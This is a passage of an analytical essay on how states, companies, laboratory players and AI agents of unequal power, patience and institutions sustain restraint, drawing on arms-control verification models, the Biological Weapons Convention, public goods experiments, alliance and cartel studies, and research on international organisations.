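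In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to prevent it. In each period B can invest in new weapons at a cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. A can offer B concessions for not arming, and B will keep such a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished B. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, so it is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if A detects the investment, or if the investment succeeds and everyone sees the weapons.

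In an example with invented numbers, the two states dispute something worth 10 a year, or 100 in all at a discount factor of 0.9. War would leave A with 65 and B with 20, so it would destroy 15. New weapons would raise what B gets from war from 20 to 70. If a year's investment in them costs 1 and has a 20 percent chance of success, a deal requires A to have at least a 49 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If satellites and spies provide that chance, the two can make a deal without inspectors, but if they provide only 10 percent, B has to open its territory to inspection.

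Suppose that each additional 10 percentage points of detection also reveals enough about B's defences to move 1 from B's war payoff to A's. The deal now needs at least a 57 percent chance of detection, because B is weaker and would gain more from new weapons. Above 71 percent, attacking B becomes so attractive to A that no division of the 100 can satisfy both, so inspection works only between those two figures. If each 10 points moves 2 instead of 1, the deal needs at least 69 percent but B can safely allow at most 41 percent, so no level of inspection works.

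The model implies that if inspection revealed only whether a side was complying, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because neither would lose anything by making monitoring nearly perfect.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to hide a laboratory. Inspectors could not check the office or the palaces without learning how to reach him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

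The same reasoning helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through the years it took to build. They might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought they would notice a large one. But a commercial aircraft factory could switch to making bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because it had let its stocks of war material run down. If France had seen what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

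These cases and the Cold War took place amid arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. States might have failed to agree for other reasons, so the fear of inspection didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents of arms control mainly exploit the lack of safe inspection. But their account of the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles suggests that bureaucracies matter in their own right. Soviet leaders accepted inspectors after concluding that the generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

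American officials also changed their minds before that treaty, dropping their proposal for inspections at any time and in any place when they realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The eventual plan included a sensor at one production plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The plan left some room for cheating, but both sides thought it would catch enough.

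### Open states and closed ones

When one member is much more open than the other, each needs something different from an agreement. Suppose that newspapers, public budgets and legislative hearings give outsiders a 50 percent chance of detecting a breach in an open state, and that secrecy reduces that chance to 10 percent in a closed one. In the first example above, the closed state would have enough information about its partner without inspectors, but the open state would need to send some. The closed state would gain little from an exchange of inspectors and would reveal much more than its partner, because it had kept more hidden.

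This is close to what happened in the Cold War. American officials believed that their country's openness put it at a disadvantage and wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. Coe and Vaynman expect two open states to agree on arms limits more easily than a pair that includes a closed one. Two equally closed states would run similar risks, but their similarity would not help either see what the other was doing.

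Openness also varies within a state. The American retreat from unlimited inspections showed that an open society can have very secret weapons laboratories. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to check but can also give each side more information to exploit in a war. According to War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, verifying agreements on AI is likely to raise the same difficulty.

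The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By the time the convention took effect in March 1975, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Together with military laboratories, it developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

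In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Good evidence of the wider programme reached the West only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Soviet Union had therefore broken the convention for more than fourteen years before its partners learned much about the programme.

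The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and a secret programme of that size would have been much harder to hide from Congress and the press. But a government that lies to its own public may not believe what other governments say publicly. Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991.

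By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the two sides should not have been able to reach this agreement, because nobody could verify compliance. It was probably possible because the United States gave up so little. President Nixon had already renounced the weapons, and his advisers thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. A state can sign an agreement it can't verify if it would restrain itself anyway, but it has no assurance that the others will do the same.

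Soviet secrecy made the Biological Weapons Convention hard to verify, but even an open country is difficult to inspect, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, partly to protect its biodefence research and its companies' trade secrets.

### Likeness or democracy?

If democracies make more credible promises and are easier to inspect, pairs of democracies should cooperate well. But if they do, the reason might instead be that they are alike. Comparing them with pairs of autocracies and with mixed pairs helps separate the two explanations.

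| If this is true | Two democracies | One of each | Two autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every democratic member helps | most cooperation | less | least |
| The less reliable member decides the outcome | most cooperation | little | little |
| Likeness helps | much cooperation | least | much |

Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, compared how pairs of states dealt with each other during the Cold War. Two democracies cooperated more readily than a mixed pair, and so did two autocracies, as the likeness explanation predicts. She attributes this to the constraints that domestic institutions place on leaders, and hardly at all to sympathy between similar governments. Democratic leaders can commit themselves more credibly, but a failed policy hurts them badly and they find it hard to change policy. Autocrats commit less credibly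 but can survive a failure and adjust quickly. Two autocrats can risk a deal because both can react if it goes wrong, whereas a democracy that deals with an autocrat may be stuck with a policy that its partner has dropped.

The main objection is that states with similar institutions may cooperate because they want similar things. In the Cold War most rich democracies belonged to one camp and most communist states to another, so a cooperative pair may have shared a patron or an enemy. Gartzke (2000), in *Preferences and the Democratic Peace*, similarly argues that states that vote alike in the UN General Assembly fight less, and that this accounts for much of the peace between democracies. John Oneal and Bruce Russett replied that democracy makes those states vote alike. If they are right, controlling for voting similarity hides part of democracy's effect on peace.

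Brian Lai and Dan Reiter (2000) examined alliances among all pairs of states from 1816 to 1992. After 1945, states with similar regimes were more likely to be allies, but two democracies were no more likely to ally than two autocracies. This also suggests that similarity matters more than democracy, though the pattern is largely confined to the decades when two blocs organised most alliances. Douglas Gibler and Scott Wolford (2006) argued that the order of events matters too, since some states became democratic after they had joined an alliance. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949 and remained one until 1974, so a count of alliances in 1980 would include Portugal and Britain as two allied democracies. Spain, by contrast, became a democracy before it joined NATO in 1982.

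Similar institutions may also matter more when they are rare. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) found that democracies were eager to ally with each other when there were few of them. As democracy spread, it became a weaker reason to choose one ally over another, and other shared interests mattered more.

Treating all autocracies as one type can hide differences that matter to a partner. In a one-party state, senior officials may be able to remove a leader who damages their interests, and the leader may need their agreement to change policy. A personal dictator who controls appointments and the secret police faces no such check. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) compared types of autocracy using millions of events extracted by computer from news reports between 1990 and 2004, and found that one-party states cooperated more than personal dictatorships and military regimes. News reports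 cover some countries far better than others, which weakens the comparison. The one-party states also included China and Vietnam, which were opening their economies in those years and had other reasons to improve their foreign relations.

More recent studies of conflict have similar results. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, found that pairs of dominant-party regimes came into military conflict about as often as pairs of democracies. Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the International Sources of Cooperation*, found that autocracies central to the network of trade agreements started fewer military disputes, though peaceful autocracies may also find it easier to obtain such agreements. Neither result is direct evidence about restraint, because avoiding a fight is less demanding than keeping a promise that requires sacrifice.

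Leaders who answer to their party may still break an agreement with the party's approval. In 1964 the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev, partly because of his erratic foreign policy, so senior officials could punish a Soviet leader. A decade later the same small circle of officials approved the biological weapons programme, and nobody outside it could object.

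## Experiments with mixed groups of people and of AI agents

The states in the earlier cases usually differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected their restraint. In a laboratory, researchers can assign one difference at random and keep everything else the same, often using the public goods game.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a typical version of the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round, which they can keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, which are split equally among all four players, so a contributor gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token given. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything,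 that player ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24.

Contributing corresponds to restraint, and keeping the tokens corresponds to a breach. If the players respond to any breach by never contributing again, the threshold discount factor is (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5, the same as in the two-party game described earlier.

### When unequal means help

In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) let players differ in endowment, the number of tokens they receive each round, and in productivity, the number by which the game multiplies their contributions. Both are differences in power, since they determine how much a player can do for the others or withhold from them.

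Suppose two players have endowments e₁ and e₂ and productivities r₁ and r₂, and share the proceeds equally. Player 1 saves e₁ by contributing nothing, but loses its half of what the contribution would have produced, so it gains (1 − r₁/2)e₁ in that round. If player 2 then stops contributing too, player 1 loses r₂e₂/2 in every later round, less the same saving. Full contribution can last only if

δ ≥ (2 − r₁)e₁/(r₂e₂),

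and the same must hold for player 2 with the numbers swapped. Here δ is the chance that another round follows, which has the same effect as a discount factor. A rich player is hard to restrain because it has a lot to keep, while a poor partner has little to withhold in return.

Hauser and colleagues tested five combinations. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Treatment | Player 1 | Player 2 | Lowest δ for full contribution | Tokens gained if both contribute everything |
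|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 tokens, × 1.6 | 50 tokens, × 1.6 | 0.25 | 60 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 tokens, × 1.6 | 25 tokens, × 1.6 | 0.75 | 60 |
| Unequal productivities | 50 tokens, × 1.9 | 50 tokens, × 1.3 | 0.37 | 60 |
| Aligned: the more productive player is richer | 75 tokens, × 1.9 | 25 tokens, × 1.3 | 0.23 | 75 |
| Misaligned: the more productive player is poorer | 25 tokens, × 1.9 | 75 tokens, × 1.3 | none is high enough | 45 |

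The researchers recruited 436 people online, and 203 pairs finished at least 20 rounds. Aligned pairs earned the most. Both players contributed everything in about 58 percent of rounds in aligned pairs, compared with about 16 percent in misaligned pairs. In aligned pairs, the richer player usually gave the same share as the poorer one, even though this meant giving 75 tokens when the poorer player gave 25. In misaligned pairs, the richer player often gave only as many tokens as the poorer one.

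These groups benefited from an unequal split of tokens because it offset a difference in productivity, much as unequal stakes helped the treaties only when costs followed the right pattern. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, full contribution is easiest to sustain when the more productive player has about 69 of the 100 tokens. Above about 93, no value of δ is high enough to sustain it. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the right split is harder to find when nobody knows exactly how productive each player is.

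Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the experiment in person with students in Beijing. Pairs contributed about 70 percent of their tokens under full equality, unequal productivities or aligned inequality, but only about 55 percent under misaligned inequality. In groups of four, aligned and misaligned groups contributed similar amounts, but the aligned groups still earned more because a larger share of their contributions came from productive players. So part of the advantage of aligned inequality may come from productive players having more tokens to contribute, even if people are no more willing to cooperate.

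### Agreeing on who gives how much

Restraint sometimes achieves little until it reaches a certain level. For example, a fish stock may collapse unless the total catch stays below a limit. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang modelled this with a threshold game, in which each player receives a fixed reward only if total contributions reach a target.

In one treatment, a rich player had 36 tokens and a poor player had 12. They had to contribute a total of 24 to earn a reward of 20 each. If both give 12, the rich player ends with 44 tokens and the poor player with 20. If both give half of what they have, the rich player gives 18 and ends with 38, while the poor player gives 6 and ends with 26. Both players do better under either split than if they give nothing, but each has reason to think the split that leaves them with more is fair. If both act on that view, the rich player gives 12 and the poor player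 6, so they miss the target and lose the 18 tokens they contributed.

Players with unequal endowments missed the target more often than players with equal ones, even when the richer player was also more productive. Pairs failed mostly in the early rounds, before they had learned what to expect from each other. Groups of four did badly throughout. Three of the five treatments for pairs reused data from earlier work, but the results for groups of four were new.

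Differences in productivity alone caused much less trouble. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?* (2023) describes an experiment in which two players who differed only in this way soon settled on equal contributions. They could have earned more together if the more productive player had given more, but they seem to have preferred a rule both could see as fair. A simple rule, such as a common cap on emissions, may therefore be worth some inefficiency.

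Alessandro Tavoni, Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues studied the same problem in 2011 with groups of six. Each player had €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected less than €120, there was a 50 percent chance that everyone would lose whatever they had kept. In the unequal groups, the experimenters fixed the first three rounds so that half of the players still had €40 and the others had €28. Without communication, five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal groups did. When players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded.

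In the successful unequal groups, the richer players tended to make up for their earlier low contributions. Each treatment had only ten groups, so chance could account for much of the difference. Groups can also reach a target without sharing the work fairly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that players with fewer resources carried a disproportionate share of the burden in a similar game.

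Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, found that even very limited communication helped. They gave 351 Chinese students equal endowments and the same choice of contributing 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds, with the same 50 percent risk if they failed. In some groups, players answered up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and saw only the majority's answers.

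| Group size | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Groups that could not communicate often gave up once they had fallen behind. Communication kept the more cooperative players contributing, but hardly changed the behavior of those who had been giving little. Groups of eleven that communicated still did worse than groups of three that did not, though there were only eight groups of eleven in each condition.

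### Punishing different breaches

Herrmann and colleagues ran their experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities, with and without punishment. When punishment was possible, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay 1 token to take 3 from any of them. They stayed in the same group for ten rounds but never learned who had punished them.

Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. With punishment, the range was much wider, from 5.7 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Melbourne's average rose to 14.1, while Athens's fell slightly from 6.4. In every city, players punished some people who had contributed at least as much as they themselves had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. People contributed less in cities where antisocial punishment was more common.

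Revenge is one likely reason for antisocial punishment. A low contributor who has lost tokens may suspect the high contributors and punish them in the next round. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law, and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but China did not fit the pattern. There was one group of students from each city, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of democracy from other differences between countries.

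Antisocial punishment can also be hard to identify. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) note that some researchers compare the punished player's contribution with the group average, while others compare it with the punisher's. Herrmann and colleagues used the second method. By that measure, punishment is antisocial if a player who gave 5 tokens punishes someone who gave 10, even if the punisher hopes to push everyone towards 20. Herrmann and colleagues accept that some of the punishment may have had this aim.

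Players may also disagree about the standard, and then punishment can destroy cooperation even though everyone is trying to enforce a rule. Suppose two rich players have 30 tokens each and two poor players have 10 each, in a game that otherwise follows the same rules. The rich players think everyone should give 10 tokens, and do so. The poor players think everyone should give half of what they have, so they give 5. All four have followed their own rule, but each has given 5 tokens too few by the other pair's standard.

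The 30 tokens they contribute return 12 to each player, which leaves each rich player with 32 and each poor player with 17. Suppose every player then spends 1 token to punish each of the two players who broke his or her rule. Each player spends 2 tokens on punishing others and loses 6 more from being punished. The rich end with 24 each and the poor with 9, less than the 30 and 10 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The same thing will happen in the next round unless one side changes its mind.

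Inequality does not always produce rival standards. In an experiment by Kingsley, players took from a shared resource, as people do when they fish the same waters, instead of contributing to a project. Without punishment, equal and unequal groups earned about the same. After counting the costs of punishment, Kingsley found that allowing it lowered the earnings of equal groups but hardly changed those of unequal groups. Both took similar amounts from the resource when punishment was possible, so the equal groups probably wasted more on punishing each other.

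A coalition can reduce this danger by defining in advance what counts as a breach, as arms treaties do with numerical limits. But members may still think their limits are unfair.

### People from different societies in the same group

Herrmann and colleagues compared groups from different cities but never put people from Boston and Athens in the same group. A mixed group might settle somewhere between the two, adopt one city's habits, or do worse than either because its members misread each other's punishments.

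Wang, Jusup and colleagues tested mixed groups by repeating their threshold game with 112 volunteers from 33 nations. Success rates were nearly the same as among the Chinese students, and communication helped again. The test was small, since 112 people can fill only about five groups of each size. It also left out punishment, where Herrmann and colleagues found the greatest differences between cities.

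The players were also anonymous, so they could not treat others differently because of where they came from. People often do so when they know a partner's nationality. In 2021 Angelo Romano and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 18,000 people in 42 nations decided how much to give to a partner in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. On average they gave more to partners from their own nation than to foreigners. Governments know whom they are dealing with, so results from anonymous groups may overstate how well mixed coalitions would cooperate.

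### From students to governments and companies

The players in these experiments had little to lose. Those in Hauser and colleagues' study earned an average bonus of $1.70, and the pairs in Beijing earned about €9 each. The ten rounds in Wang, Jusup and colleagues' study took 35 to 50 minutes. A government that restrains itself for ten years may give up billions, and its rivals may change in ways that nobody expected when it signed the agreement.

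Each player was also a single person. Players did not need a legislature's consent, face an election or keep a predecessor's promises. Nor did they have to settle an internal dispute before choosing, as a company might when its safety team wants to hold back and its sales team does not. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how differences in institutions affect restraint.

The rules also removed other difficulties. In most of the games, players learned exactly what each of the others had contributed, so nobody could hide a breach, and there was no trade-off between inspection and security. Nobody could leave the group and still enjoy its benefits, as outsiders can in the membership game. These simplifications probably make cooperation easier than it is in practice. But most of the players could not talk for months, pay each other or write down their rules, as real negotiators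 can.

The most useful result is probably that people disagreed about fair shares even in such simple conditions. The players in Beijing knew each other's endowments and the exact target, but they still missed it more often when their endowments were unequal. Governments that also dispute the facts are unlikely to find it easier to agree.

### Groups of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents can run longer and cost less than experiments with people, and researchers can set what each agent values. In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. They varied how much weight each agent gave to its own reward compared with the rewards of others. In one game, the agents gathered apples that grew back unless they stripped a patch bare. Agents trained in mixed populations learned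 behaviour that worked well in a wider range of situations than those trained among agents with the same preferences. This suggests that meeting different partners is good training, but it doesn't show that a mixed group keeps to a limit better than a group of equally cooperative agents.

In *Cooperation and Coordination in Heterogeneous Populations with Interaction Diversity*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to study how much different kinds of agent should mix. Agents meet in pairs. A strong agent can complete a task alone by giving up 2 points, while two weak agents must each give up 1. Suppose a completed task is worth 5 points to a strong agent and 4 to a weak one. If agents meet only the other kind, the strong agents do all the work and the weak ones benefit without contributing, much like the small members of Olson's privileged group. If agents meet only their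 own kind, some strong agents leave the work to other strong agents.

In this example, cooperation by everyone can last if agents meet their own kind between 25 and 80 percent of the time. Weak agents then meet each other often enough to need a habit of contributing, and strong agents meet weak ones often enough that they do not rely on others to contribute. Gifts from strong agents to weak ones can help, but Guo and colleagues find that gifts that are too large undermine cooperation. Their agents follow fixed strategies that spread when they earn high payoffs, so they cannot bargain or explain themselves as people can.

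In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents based on language models play a public goods game in which they could choose to join a group that allowed punishment. Contributions stayed high with some models and declined with others. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, often cooperated less than simpler ones. A coalition of agents from different developers might therefore contain members that differ considerably in how much they cooperate, even if all of them had the same instructions.

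Giorgio Piatti and colleagues studied restraint more directly in 2024. Five agents fished in a lake that held at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish they left doubled each month up to that limit. The agents could therefore take 10 tons each a month indefinitely. The best of the 15 models tested kept the shared resource from collapsing for the full 12 months in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents that could not talk to each other overused it by about a fifth more. These models are now at least two years old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

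Most of these groups used a single model with the same instructions for every agent, so they resemble Herrmann and colleagues' separate cities more than a mixed coalition. In one variation, a newcomer that aimed only to maximise its own catch joined four agents that had already learned to fish sustainably, and the lake collapsed more often. If the four continue to take 10 tons each and the newcomer takes 20, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, which is too little for the same catch in the third. The four can prevent this only by taking less or by persuading the newcomer to stop.

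## How long mixed coalitions last, and why members leave

An agreement lasts only as long as the members most tempted to break it comply. In the repeated game described earlier, a member holds back if its discount factor reaches a threshold that depends on its payoffs. When members differ in patience or payoffs, some clear their thresholds easily and others barely do. If conditions worsen for everyone, the member with the smallest margin breaks the agreement first. That member may care more about the goal than some others do. For example, a government that badly wants to save a fish stock may still allow more fishing if it faces an election next month.

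### When one member is less patient

With the earlier payoffs of 5 for a lone breach, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual breach, the threshold discount factor is 0.5, so a member with a discount factor of 0.4 will breach. Suppose its partner pays it 0.6 in every period in which both hold back. Restraint is now worth 3.6 to the impatient member, so its threshold falls to (5 − 3.6)/(5 − 1) = 0.35 and it holds back. But the partner keeps only 2.4, so its threshold rises to (5 − 2.4)/(5 − 1) = 0.65.

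A payment lowers the recipient's threshold by as much as it raises the payer's, so the two thresholds always add up to 1. Some payment can therefore hold the pair together if and only if their discount factors add up to at least 1. A member with a discount factor of 0.7 is patient enough to pay a member with 0.4 to stay, but another member with 0.4 is not.

The economist Joseph Harrington found a similar result for price-fixing companies in 1989. Suppose the companies earn a total profit of 1 a year by keeping the price high. A company that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once and earns nothing in the price war that follows. For a company with share *s* and discount factor δ, staying is worth *s*/(1 − δ), so it stays if *s* is at least 1 − δ. Three companies with different discount factors would need the following shares.

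| Discount factor | Smallest share that keeps the company in | If each gets a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | stays |
| 0.7 | 30% | stays |
| 0.5 | 50% | leaves |

The smallest shares the companies will accept add up to 90 percent, so they can find a division that holds, but an equal division fails. The most impatient company gets at least half of the market. The others may well resent this, and since nobody can observe a discount factor, each of them has a reason to act impatient.

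Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner showed in 1999 that parties with unequal patience can also gain by trading over time. Suppose a member with a discount factor of 0.8 gives 1 now to a member with a discount factor of 0.4, and gets 2 back in the next period. The patient member gains 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, and the impatient one gains 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. But when the repayment is due, the impatient member has already had its benefit and has to give up 2 for the sake of a future it values less than its partner does. A coalition is therefore safer if it rewards such a member after each period of restraint rather than in advance.

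Negotiators can allow for differences in patience that exist when they sign, but they can only guess at what will change later. If two members with discount factors of 0.6 agree on 3 each, and a financial crisis then lowers one member's to 0.4, the agreement will break unless they change the terms in time. The same should be true of differences in power, values and institutions, so a coalition may survive the differences it planned for and still fail when its members change.

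### Alliances whose members change

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. They compared the members in each year of an alliance with what they had been when they signed it, and recorded how each alliance ended.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke it or withdrew early | 105 | 8.8 |
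| The members replaced its main obligations | 75 | 14.3 |
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 |
| It was still running, or a new treaty continued it | 44 | not counted |

Alliances that members broke had lasted slightly longer on average than those that ended on schedule, so duration is a poor measure of how well members keep their commitments.

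Alliances were more likely to end early if a member changed after signing. If either member's share of world power had shifted by more than 10 percent since the alliance began, the risk of an early end in any given year was 88 percent higher. If either had moved at least 2 points on an 11-point scale of democracy or autocracy, the risk was 53 percent higher. Nearly all of the added risk came from members violating the agreement. The estimates imply that a shift in power raised the risk of a violation by about 154 percent and a change in institutions raised it by about 76 percent, but neither clearly affected the chance that the allies would renegotiate.

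Differences in power at the start had the opposite effect. An alliance between a major and a minor power was 59 percent less likely to end in a violation than one between two states of the same rank. Leeds and Savun draw on the political scientist James Morrow, who argued that in unequal alliances the strong state offers protection and the weak one offers support on other matters. Alliances that also included promises on trade, territory or other non-military matters were 62 percent less likely to end in a violation, which supports the earlier argument for issue linkage.

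These results are less direct evidence about difference than they seem, because allies can change without becoming less alike. Two allies that became democracies in the same decade would count as changed, though they would be as similar as before. Leeds and Savun also excluded pure non-aggression pacts, which are the closest to restraint because they only require members not to attack each other. The alliances they kept mostly promise help in a war, and a member may not find out for decades whether its partner will provide it.

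The design of an alliance affected how it ended. Alliances with a fixed term were 168 percent more likely to end in renegotiation and no more likely to end in a violation. A fixed term gives members a set date to revise the agreement to reflect how they have changed. Formal ratification had no clear effect on violations. Alliances that required more joint military preparation in peacetime were more likely to be broken, which Leeds and Savun had not expected and could not fully explain. They suggest that some demanding alliances may fail because members quarrel early on about how to carry them out, as happened with a 1980 plan to merge the Syrian and Libyan armed forces.

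### Leaving an organisation, and ending one

An alliance of two ends when either member leaves, but a larger coalition can lose a member and continue. In their policy brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, about 80 percent of them voluntary. Voluntary exits average three or four a year across all countries and organisations, and the rate has not risen.

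Members are most likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from the others' or when they are losing power. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain both patterns by treating withdrawal as a form of bargaining. A member whose preferences are far from the others' can't get what it wants by voting, so it threatens to leave. A member losing power has reason to make that threat soon. If it pays 30 percent of the budget now and expects to pay 20 percent in ten years, its departure would hurt the others less later. A member gaining power does better to wait, because its departure would hurt them more later.

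Other evidence on withdrawals mostly fits this account. Members carry out only about one in ten threats to leave. The United States, for example, gave notice in 2018 that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, but stayed after obtaining better terms for its postal services. About half of the states that leave later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, under President Reagan and returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

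Researchers still dispute why members withdraw. Across about 200 withdrawals since 1945, diverging votes in the UN General Assembly and earlier exits by other members were better predictors than nationalism. But political scientist Seung-Whan Choi re-examined the question in 2022 and concluded that nationalism was an important cause. The two explanations are hard to separate because a nationalist government may also change how its country votes at the UN. The finding on votes also doesn't show how members came to diverge. Some drifted away after joining, but others may have differed from the start.

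Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas did not find that states were more likely to leave organisations with stronger enforcement. This is some evidence that strict rules don't drive members away, although the states most afraid of enforcement may never have joined.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, found that withdrawals generally do not kill an organisation, but that the exit of a founding member can hasten its end. When a founder leaves, the organisation loses more than a vote, because founders are often the members that pay most and whose interests shaped the rules.

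Organisations nevertheless cease to exist quite often. Of the 561 that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 were gone by 2015, after lasting 23 years on average. Those with members from all over the world were much more likely to survive than regional ones, and European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. A large and varied membership also lowered the risk, perhaps because members elsewhere still need the organisation when one region is in crisis.

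This may be only weak evidence about restraint in mixed coalitions, though it seems encouraging about how long they last. The longest-lived organisations include those that coordinate the world's post and telecommunications. Like the states with a common radio standard, their members gain little by breaking the rules. Security organisations, whose members are more tempted to break them, ended more often. Successful organisations also attract new members, so a large membership may be a result of survival as well as a cause.

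Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organisations and distinguished death from replacement, in which a new organisation takes over the work. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had merged into another body. Replacement was more likely when an organisation's members voted differently at the UN, but these differences had no clear effect on death. Members that had grown apart apparently tended to set up a new body on different terms rather than stop cooperating, as when the World Trade Organization replaced GATT.

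Staff size was the strongest predictor of an organisation's survival. Organisations with more than 50 employees had roughly a tenth of the risk of smaller ones, and only four of them ceased to exist, including the League of Nations and the Soviet bloc's economic council. Officials can help an organisation survive by brokering compromises, finding new tasks and resisting attempts to close it. But states also hire more staff for organisations they value, and Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations. Staff numbers were also missing for a third of the sample, mostly for organisations that had failed. Clauses that made a treaty easier to amend or leave had no clear effect on survival.

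An organisation can also outlive the cooperation it was meant to support. Julia Gray found in 2018 that nearly two fifths of the international economic organisations she studied were "zombies", which still existed but achieved very little. A fishery commission that meets every year counts as alive in most of these data, even if its members stopped keeping to their quotas long ago.

### Companies that fix prices

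Cartels allow a more direct measure of restraint. Companies in a cartel agree to keep prices high or output low, so each gives up sales it could win by undercutting the rest. Most countries ban such agreements, so members can't sue each other for a breach and have to enforce the terms themselves. Notes that prosecutors later seize often show when the restraint began, who broke it and what the others did.

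In 2006, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed dozens of studies of cartels. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year and others lasted more than a decade. Cheating ended some of them, but more often the trouble came from new competitors or from market changes that the members' agreement didn't allow for.

In 2011 they analysed about 80 international cartels that authorities had prosecuted since 1990. These lasted about eight years on average, and most ended because the authorities intervened. Three of the results bear on unequal members:

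- Changes in the companies' own financial condition, which affect how much they value future profits, influenced how long a cartel lasted. General interest rates did not.
- Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members when sales shifted were less likely to break up.
- Cartels that punished suspected cheating with price wars were more likely to break up.

The first result is what we would expect if members differ in patience, since a company close to bankruptcy will take sales today even if a price war follows. The third seems to contradict the repeated game, in which the threat of punishment holds members back, but the cartels that did punish may already have been the weakest, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The sample also includes only cartels that the authorities caught, so it may miss the most stable ones.

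Economists disagree about whether differences in cost weaken a cartel. In an invented example, customers buy 14 − *P* units at price *P*, and a unit costs one company 2 and the other 6. As a monopolist, the first company would charge 8 and earn 36, while the second would charge 10. In a price war, the first can charge just under 6, take every customer and earn about 32. An equal split of sales at a price of 9 would earn it only 17.5, so it has no reason to accept that split.

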